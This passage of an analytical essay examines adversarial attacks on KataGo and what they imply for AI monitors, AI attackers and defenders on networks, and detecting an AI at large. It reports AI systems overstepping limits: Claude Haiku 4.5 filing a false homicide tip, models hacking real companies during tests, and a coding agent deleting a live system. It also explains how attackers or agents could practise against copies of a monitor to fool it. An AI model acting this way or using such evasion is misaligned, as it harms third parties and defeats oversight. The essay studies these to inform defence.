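*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack, which the researchers first made public in 2022. They could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position as often as they liked, but they couldn't see the numbers inside it. The network stayed the same throughout.

Their program, the *adversary*, began by playing at random. It played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves, because its task was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched further.

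The first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game. Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules, then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass until passing made no difference to the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched version, and this one found a much deeper weakness.

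The new adversary builds a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join up in a closed loop. The adversary then gradually surrounds the loop from the outside, which took more than a hundred moves in one game analysed on the study's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would. But for most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the loop.

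| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the patched version and the last two for the original. With 4,096 steps, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary would have taken one graphics processor about six years, roughly 14% of the processor time that Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo.

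### Why "stronger" can go round in a circle

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. "Taller than" is a *transitive* relation, meaning that if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cem, then Ann is taller than Cem. "Beats" need not be transitive, as this circle shows. An Elo rating can't represent the circle because it gives each player a single number.

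Rock-paper-scissors has the same circle and is small enough for us to calculate exploitability exactly. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. When both sides play perfectly, each averages 0. A player's exploitability is how far above 0 the best-suited opponent can average against that player.

| Player's strategy | Average against a random opponent | Best-suited opponent | Exploitability |
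|---|---|---|---|
| Each choice a third of the time | 0 | Nobody gains anything | 0 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | Always paper | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | Always paper | 1 |

In the middle row, an opponent who always plays paper wins half of the games and loses a quarter, a gain of 0.25 per game. All three players do equally well against a random opponent, so we can't tell from their average results how badly each one does in the worst case.

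Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate KataGo's exploitability. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound on that exploitability. If researchers attack a system and fail, they may not have found the right opponent.

The difference between average and worst-case performance can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a monitor stops 99.9% of ordinary attacks but only 4.3% of attacks by people who know its blind spot. The patched KataGo beat the adversary 4.3% of the time at 4,096 steps. If one attacker in 1,000 knows the blind spot, the monitor still stops 99.8% of attacks overall. If more attackers learn about it and half of them use it, the monitor stops 52%.

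### People and other programs

The adversary had found a repeatable strategy, not just a freak sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone.

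People have no such advantage in ordinary play. 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost to KataGo once and then beat it twice. Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently didn't use the loop.

Several other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though both were far stronger than it was at normal Go. People using the loop strategy beat these two programs and others, including Tencent's FineArt. Running several of these programs side by side would therefore have given less protection than one would expect from their number.

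### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

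*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The table's third column gives the computing used to train the adversary as a share of the computing used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | KataGo-style program's search steps | Adversary's training | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loop positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
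| The same version | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| The same version, attacked without a loop | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| More practice, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| The same, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The first defence used the KataGo developers' existing method with more practice positions. It made the program hard to beat with old loops but not with new ones. One adversary also found a weakness unrelated to loops. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack worked less well when KataGo searched further. The developers added positions from both kinds of attack to KataGo's practice, but another adversary still won 56% of games against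 the May 2024 version using a larger loop.

The second defence simulated an arms race. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the current adversary until its results stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, which had trained against that final version, won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps. All nine adversaries used loops, and Tseng and colleagues say a person would find the differences between the adversaries subtle and none of them harder to deal with.

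After the arms race, KataGo could protect itself from the separately trained adversary by searching further. That adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. However, the training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With equal search, the version from before the arms race won 66% of games against the version from after it.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced the type of network. KataGo's *convolutional* network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudged large loops. They trained a *transformer*, a type of network that can compare distant points directly, until it reached roughly the level of top human players. The original adversary, which had never played the transformer before, won 2.5% of games against it, and an adversary with further training won 78%.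 The further-trained adversary had used more than four times as much computing as the transformer, but its success showed that the weakness was not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions.

Across the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This is encouraging for a defender who can respond to each attack. But finding a new attack still took only a fraction of the computing used to train KataGo, and a single attack was enough to beat it.

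### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, presents a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers started games from 24 positions that already contained loops and played each position 30 times. The original adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. This is a large improvement against an old attack, but every fixed version of KataGo had also improved against old attacks. Ju and colleagues left designing new adversaries to future work.

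In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Groups of stones differ in size, in the number of empty points next to them and in how they interact with other groups, which creates far more cases than anyone could add to the training by hand. Some of the rules of thumb KataGo learned work for ordinary groups but fail when a group connects back to itself. In August 2026 KataGo's developers released transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* says give significantly stronger analysis. The earlier transformer's defeats are a reason not to assume that stronger play has removed the weakness.

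### Which defenders are as exposed as KataGo

The original attack depended on the researchers being able to query a copy of KataGo without limit while KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats.

A company meets both conditions if its monitor is a language model that anyone can download and the company doesn't update it often. An attacker can run the same model privately, try thousands of ways to disguise a theft, and attack only after finding one that works, so the company never sees the failed attempts. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches could be vulnerable too, because an agent able to run copies of itself could use one to practise deceiving the monitor.

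A company is better off keeping its monitor private, because attackers then have to practise on a different system, or on the real one, where any failure could raise the alarm. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo but at most 6% against programs it hadn't trained on. Changing one of KataGo's settings was also enough to defeat one adversary, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the study's website, though the researchers thought that training with the new setting would have produced a different adversary. Pelrine's success also shows that a person who understands why an attack works may be able to transfer it to a system they can't copy.

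Monitors built on commercial models that attackers can use through a paid service fall between these two cases. The provider can limit the number of queries, look for accounts that keep submitting variations of the same trick, and retrain the model. These measures don't help if the attacker needs only a few queries or spreads them over many accounts.

Human security teams are much less like KataGo because they are hard to copy and can learn during an attack. But KataGo's developers could study each defeat and improve the program, because losing a game did no damage. A defender can learn from attempted data thefts in the same way, as long as the company survives the first few. If a single successful attack would do irreversible harm, the defender would learn from it too late to prevent that harm.

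Defenders can also use this method against a dangerous AI. Its developer has a copy of the model and can train adversaries to look for its blind spots before releasing it. A weaker system, or a group of people, might then be able to stop a much more capable one, just as the adversary beat KataGo. This would work less well if the AI had changed since the developer last had a copy.

### Whether a general reasoner would adapt

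KataGo can't remember its last game. A person who had lost two large loops of stones would look out for loops in the third game, and Wu says people usually learn the idea quickly once someone explains it. An AI agent based on a language model could plausibly read the records of its defeats, work out what they had in common and write itself a warning. This is the best reason not to treat KataGo as a model for every intelligent defender. Much of its failure comes from narrowness, and a more general intelligence could correct a mistake that KataGo needs many training examples to unlearn.

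But the defender can adapt during the first attack only if it notices that something is wrong. KataGo had plenty of time to search, but its search relied on a network that rated the loop as safe. A general reasoner might get suspicious when an opponent keeps making bad moves in the same part of the board, or it might dismiss them as mistakes, especially if it has already beaten thousands of weak opponents. The studies of human reasoning suggest that intelligence would be of limited help in noticing the problem.

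The monitor also has to retain the lesson, which it can't do if the company starts a new session for every log file. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while an adversary looks for a weakness. Such a defence would remove one of the conditions that made the KataGo attack possible, though an attacker might then try to teach it the wrong lessons.

A simpler remedy is to add a defender with different weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if it never makes a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. None of the defended programs met this standard, because amateurs can almost always handle these attacks. An amateur could have saved most of KataGo's lost games by taking over for a few moves. But the definition assumes an all-knowing observer who decides when to ask the person for help. Without one, the amateur would have had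 to overrule a program that was usually right and put its chance of winning at 99%. A company can partly avoid this problem with a fixed rule that applies however confident the monitor is. For example, it can block every large transfer to an unfamiliar server until an employee approves it.

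## AI attackers and AI defenders on computer networks

Attackers and defenders on a computer network have different jobs, unlike Go players, who start from the same empty board and try to do the same thing. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to cover every way in, including those it doesn't know about. But the defender owns the system, so it can inspect the software before anyone attacks and repair any flaws it finds.

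Security is the most direct test of whether a more capable defender reliably stops a threat, because AI systems already do both jobs and researchers can set them against each other. A small calculation shows how the two sides' advantages compete. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws. The defender has repaired a share *d* of them, the attacker finds a share *a*, and neither side's luck affects the other's. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

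1 − [1 − *a*(1 − *d*)]²⁰

| Share the defender has repaired | Share the attacker finds | Chance of a way in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 95% | 50% | 40% |
| 99% | 50% | 10% |

If the first row describes the situation before AI, better AI for both sides could lead to either of the other two. The attacker's gain is the same in both, so the result depends on whether the defender improves from 90% to 95% or to 99%. In practice, both sides tend to find the obvious flaws first, which helps the defender. But a flaw the defender has found and not yet repaired is as useful to an attacker as an unreported one.

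### Matches between copies of one model

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents. The teams received identical machines with security flaws, and each had 15 minutes to protect its own machine and break into the other team's, with one agent defending and another attacking. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side was more intelligent, but the defending agent had full administrator rights on its machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's address.

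The 23 matches produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

| What counted as success | Successes out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Defence: repairing at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Defence: a repair, with all services kept running | 11 (23.9%) |
| Defence: the same, and the opponent never got in | 7 (15.2%) |

By the loosest definition of success, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a statistically significant difference. By either of the stricter definitions, attackers did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but the study was too small to settle the question. By the strictest definition, the data are consistent with anything from a 30-point advantage for attackers to a 4-point advantage for defenders.

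The strictest definition also excludes 26 of the 33 defenders whose opponents never got in, either because they repaired nothing or because one of their services went down. If success only means keeping the intruder out, defence succeeded on 33 of the 46 machines (72%), though often only because the attacker was not very good.

Repairing a flaw did not visibly help keep opponents out. According to the match-by-match results, opponents got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had made a repair (32%) and 5 of the 21 others (24%). With so few matches, the difference means little, and the repairs probably did not make machines easier to enter. Some machines probably had flaws that both sides found easily, and an intruder could get in before the repair or through a different flaw. Even so, counting repairs would badly overestimate how many threats these defenders neutralised.

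Many defenders also harmed their own side. Of the 25 that made a repair, 14 lost points because their services were down. The agents often changed working settings, and people had to step in to redirect the agents. Twelve matches ended in draws, and only 3 of the 11 wins came from an attacker capturing a prize file. The other 8 went to the team whose services had stayed up longer.

Balassone and colleagues suggest that language models are naturally better at critique than at invention, which would favour defence. This may have been true of Claude Sonnet 4 with 15 minutes to work, but it fits the models of late 2026 poorly, since two of them have got through a network where nobody had planted a way in.

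### A weaker model as the defender

Matches between models of different strength are more informative about the capability gap. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) set a model called alias1 against GPT-5 and against Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten machines. Between 40% and 50% of the matches were ties, and hardly any attacks succeeded, so the results can't show how much a stronger defender helps.

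A later study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), gave attackers more time and larger networks. The researchers first tested an AI attacker on undefended simulated networks. It captured 41% of the prizes on one set of networks. In every professional exercise, some built for military training, it gained control of the network's central administration, though not always of every machine. The researchers then added AI defenders, which could strengthen the machines' security, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

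The two defenders were Claude Opus 4.6, then among the strongest models available, and alias2-mini, a small model that a company can run on its own computers. As an attacker, alias2-mini was very weak. It captured no prizes on the networks where the two defenders were later compared, and 1 of 27 on another network.

| Simulated network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
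| Two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines | Attacker captured every prize | None, with the best arrangement | Matched Opus 4.6 |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines lost | None lost | Matched Opus 4.6 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines lost | 45% fewer lost | 11 of 13 lost |

On the test networks, the small model also finished its first round of repairs in 3 to 5 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15. A defender that would have been a very poor attacker could therefore stop a far more capable one, because its administrator access and well-defined job made up for its lack of skill.

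On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place, but this made no difference to the number of machines lost. It never replaced the passwords that the attacker had obtained, and it locked itself out of the system it was protecting. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that knowing more than the attacker isn't enough when a defence requires judgment. Opus 4.6 showed better judgment and slowed the attack to a third of its speed, but still lost about six machines.

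These contests don't include a strong defender against a somewhat weaker attacker, the match that would best test the optimistic claim. Using alias2-mini as the attacker would prove little, because it captured nothing on the test networks even when unopposed. The scores also count only captured prizes and machines, not whether the network kept working for its users, and the defenders in the earlier matches did very badly at keeping it working. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the alias models and has an interest in showing that a small model is good enough.

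According to the study, its simulated networks should stay challenging because any advance in AI will help attackers and defenders equally. The results don't imply that both sides will benefit equally. An advance in finding flaws could help an attacker immediately, while the defender would still have to repair the flaws without breaking anything.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's Zero Energy test measured only attack. GPT-6 Astra broke in 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but this doesn't show that it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in 20.

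The perfect score is less striking than how quickly models reached it. In April, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps of AISI's easier simulation in only 3 of 10 attempts. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the harder test to last "for a lot longer".

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite.

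The conditions of AISI's test (no active defenders, no safeguards and extra access at the start) each leave something open.

The lack of defenders is the most important limitation. AISI had earlier acknowledged that its simulated networks had no people or tools responding to an attack, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Suppose a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour. The median run of 15.4 hours would have about a 20% chance of staying unnoticed (0.9 to the power of 15.4), and the fastest run about 57%. A model that tried to avoid detection might do better, or it might take so much longer that it gained nothing. A team that noticed the intruder would still have to shut it out.

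A company with one network to protect might be fairly content to catch 80% of intruders, but that would still let through enough attempts to satisfy an attacker who pays less than $200 for each one and has a thousand companies to choose from.

The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a customer could use it this way. But attackers can also use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In 2025, AISI found that these were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at cyberattacks, and the gap was smaller in more recent tests. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the jumps made since February 2026. If they keep up their earlier pace, a defender with the best model available has a head start of some months over an attacker with an open-weight one, though whether that is enough depends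 on how the defender uses the time.

The extra access is the hardest condition to assess, because nobody has shown how the models would have done without it. Games in which a chess engine starts without one of its pieces show that a small initial advantage can make up for a large gap in skill.

### Why defenders can't use AI as freely

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks AI currently favours attackers, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Martin (2026) summarizes his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones.

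An attack either works or it doesn't, so an AI agent can try something, see the result and try again. A defender gets no such signal, because a week with no sign of trouble may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked or that an intruder is inside and unnoticed. A failed attack may also cost the attacker just a few dollars, while a mistaken defensive measure can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each such measure and answer for it, which slows the defender to human speed. He adds that company directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a botched defence that does the same.

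The defenders who took their own services offline in the 2025 matches are good evidence for this, though more capable models may make fewer such mistakes. Chismon still supports using AI for defence. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs such as summarizing reports, and judging other jobs partly by whether anyone could reverse the damage. The NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

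Many defenders also found that leading AI models refused to help them examine flaws, since such requests can look much the same whether they come from a defender or an attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Attackers who use open-weight models don't have to pass any vetting.

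Defenders were also making progress by early November 2026. Large software companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. But none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), and many of the attackers were using cheap open models. They were succeeding against organisations that had neglected well-known precautions, and those organisations needed to take these precautions more than they needed a cleverer defender.

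### The PHP repairs and the cost of hurrying

After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Events that autumn had already shown the benefits and drawbacks of moving quickly.

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to check its code and found two critical flaws, which they reported to its developers. The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Up to that point, the defenders had used their natural advantage and found the flaws first.

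Word of the flaws leaked before the repairs were ready, and a repair protects only the websites that install it. Many people feared that attackers with AI would work out how to exploit the flaws before most websites were protected. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. They accepted a small but certain harm to avoid the risk of a larger one, which only a defender who controls the system can do.

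By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins show that working attacks existed within five days, but not why the feared mass attacks didn't follow. Prompt repairs may have prevented them, or attackers may have been slower than expected. A careful intruder might also have entered some real servers unnoticed.

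About four weeks after the repairs came out, an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed, and staff couldn't use it normally for three days. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after PHP patching. The NSA referred to "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its most important capabilities were unaffected. Four weeks is not especially fast, so haste may not have been the cause. But the NSA employs some of the world's most skilled security specialists, and a repair still disrupted its network for longer than many attacks would have.

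An organisation deciding how soon to install a security patch has to weigh the risk that the patch causes an outage against the risk of a break-in while it waits. Suppose that installing the patch at once carries a 5% chance of an outage costing $2 million, an expected cost of $100,000. Three days of testing would cut the chance to 1% and the expected cost to $20,000, a saving of $80,000. If a break-in would cost $10 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those three days is below 0.8%. AI that speeds up attackers raises that chance. A more capable defender could shorten the wait by testing patches faster, which may be among the most useful things it could do.

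### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's account.

Binance had stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean attackers in 2026. If those and the successful one were the only attempts, it stopped more than 98% of them.

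In June, a Binance engineer installed malicious software disguised as part of a popular AI coding tool. The security team noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, another engineer, who thought they were interviewing for a job, downloaded an assignment containing more malicious software, which Binance's protection missed. By 20 October, the attackers had begun spreading to other computers. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the computers of the engineers responsible for the wallets that held its customers' currency.

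The first transfers, on or about 29 October, took almost $400 million and set off an alert, which staff began to investigate. The attackers took most of the remaining money after that. Binance said it lost time because it had to work out during the theft how to revoke the access the attackers were using. It then suspended withdrawals and worked with other platforms to freeze about $2.85 billion.

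Binance failed at two points. For more than a month nobody noticed the intruder, though a more capable AI monitor might well have. Once the alert came, the staff knew something was wrong but had no quick way to stop it. More intelligence would have helped them little at that stage, but a tested procedure for cutting off access might have saved several billion dollars.

The attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools in the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new element, since every other step could have been carried out without AI. An AI defender with the authority to act the moment the alert came might have helped Binance, but attackers could have taken it over too. If attackers take over a defender that can enter every computer on a network, they gain both its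 skill and its access, and the more capable it is, the more the company loses.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested, among other arrangements, a single defender with full control of every machine. This defender can act everywhere at once, but an attacker who hijacked it would also control every machine. Giving each machine its own defender limits the damage from one hijacking, but it means running many agents that don't coordinate. If they all run on the same model, one trick may still work on all of them, as it did on the Go programs that shared a weakness.

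A company can also limit the AI's powers. An AI that can freeze withdrawals but can't make them would be of limited use to a thief. The worst it could do directly is stop customers from getting their money for a while, which Binance had to do anyway. A hijacked monitor could still fail to report a theft, so the company would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on it, such as a fixed limit on how much money can leave in an hour without approval from people using separate computers.

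## An AI at large, who would notice it and what could stop it

A company can limit what an AI does inside its own network, but once the AI has got onto other people's computers, no single administrator can revoke its access to all of them.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that other AIs could stop an AI at large. In a 2019 Facebook exchange, Stuart Russell raised the case of the coffee-fetching machine that resists being switched off. LeCun replied that designers could add new goals to a machine when they saw it behave badly, and that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack. He added that people could build a second machine solely to stop the first. He claimed that the second machine would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. In 2023 he called such systems the "AGI police". AGI stands for artificial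 general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that if one malicious person can build a dangerous AGI, large and well-funded groups can build AIs to take it down.

### What a defensive AI would need

LeCun's plan can work only if people can trust the defensive AI, that AI keeps its advantage, and stopping an attack is not much harder than launching one.

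LeCun's best argument for trusting a defender is that it can be narrow. A program that can only recognise and delete one kind of software has no use for money or influence, so it is much less worrying than a general agent. The Go program that beat KataGo was specialised in this way, but it needed unlimited practice against a fixed copy of its opponent, which defenders might not have. LeCun's rule about specialised machines was also more convincing in 2019 than it is now, because the models that broke into AISI's hardest test network were general-purpose. A defender that could keep up with such models might need broad abilities and considerable freedom to act, and people would then have to consider what it might do with them.

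Defenders have greater resources, which could help them keep their advantage, and they can use newer models than a criminal who relies on open-weight ones. They lose that lead if the AI at large is the newest model. The company that built it could then use only older models or more copies of the same one against it, and the copies may share its faults. The company could give an older model far more computing power, but nobody knows how much that would make up for the model's weaker abilities.

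Whether defence is much harder than attack depends on the field. On computer networks the evidence is mixed, and a weak model with administrator access has sometimes stopped a strong attacker. Biology looks worse for defenders, because releasing a disease takes one act while stopping it may take millions of vaccinations. LeCun argued in 2019 that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent, so something quite simple might bring down a superintelligent machine. The same example also shows that people are vulnerable to threats much less intelligent than they are. An AI would need a laboratory for a biological attack, which would give defenders some time, but only if they knew about the AI.

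### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, far from the company's most capable model, made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it from submitting forms.

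Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had not known about it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". News reports put the delay at two months, but 81 days passed between the tip and Anthropic's call.

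Anthropic had about as large an advantage as a defender could have. It had much more capable models than Haiku 4.5, was running the test itself, and could have stopped it at any time. None of this helped while nobody was looking at the right run. Whatever marked the tip as spam did more to prevent harm. It was probably a simple filter, far less intelligent than the model that wrote the tip, but it was placed where it could catch the message.

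Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the cases the company had found, including this one, had "minimal real-world impact". We therefore can't conclude that a serious attack would also go unnoticed for 81 days. People would notice a power failure much sooner than one more useless tip on a police website. But if people notice a threat only because of the damage it does, they can't respond until some damage is done.

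More harmful incidents also went unnoticed for months. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests of their hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment, but it had mistakenly been left open to the internet. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. The first break-in happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor the companies knew about any of the three until late July.

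Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it didn't cover the relevant records. Staff came across those records in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan checked 481 million records for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

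A search on that scale would be impossible without AI, so a capable defender is a real benefit here. But even a brilliant reviewer can't find anything in the 98% of records that the first scan discards. False alarms are a problem too. If Claude had wrongly flagged one record in a thousand, people would have had 9,200 harmless records to check.

After the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Cutting off access doesn't depend on anyone noticing what the AI is doing, but it also prevents tests that need the real internet.

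### Watching from the outside

The police and the hacked companies depended on Anthropic to tell them what had happened. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether outsiders could use public information to detect an AI beyond human control. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the monitoring of weapons programmes. They then listed 12 traces such an AI might leave, and rated how feasible each was to monitor and how much it would reveal.

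Only two kinds of trace rated high on both counts. One is conversations, often published by users, in which AI systems behave deceptively or defy instructions. A British research group has already used these to document hundreds of incidents. The other is work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires. Signs that an AI was copying itself across cloud computers would be very revealing, but outsiders could seldom see them unless a regulator got access to the providers' records.

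The experts had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies whose computers run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them whenever it reasons. The cloud companies can see this traffic, but other organisations are currently the ones looking for dangerous AI, so Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for sharing the data.

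The study, published in June 2026, concludes that detection from public sources is partially feasible and worth building, but that it can't work in real time or with high confidence on its own. Nobody has tested the study's methods on a real case, because there were no confirmed cases when it was published. The incidents that came to light over the following months support its caution, since Anthropic, not outside observers, discovered them.

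Their study also covers AIs that never escape, such as an agent that a company installs legitimately but that might then go beyond its job. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division had a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. Nobody may be watching, therefore, if a bookkeeping agent starts copying customer records after a year without mistakes.

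### Deciding who is attacking

Once people notice an attack, they still have to work out who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four role-playing exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran over two months from spring 2025 to test how people might do this. Participants played the senior officials who advise the President on national security, and had two hours to decide what to recommend. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had only one official.

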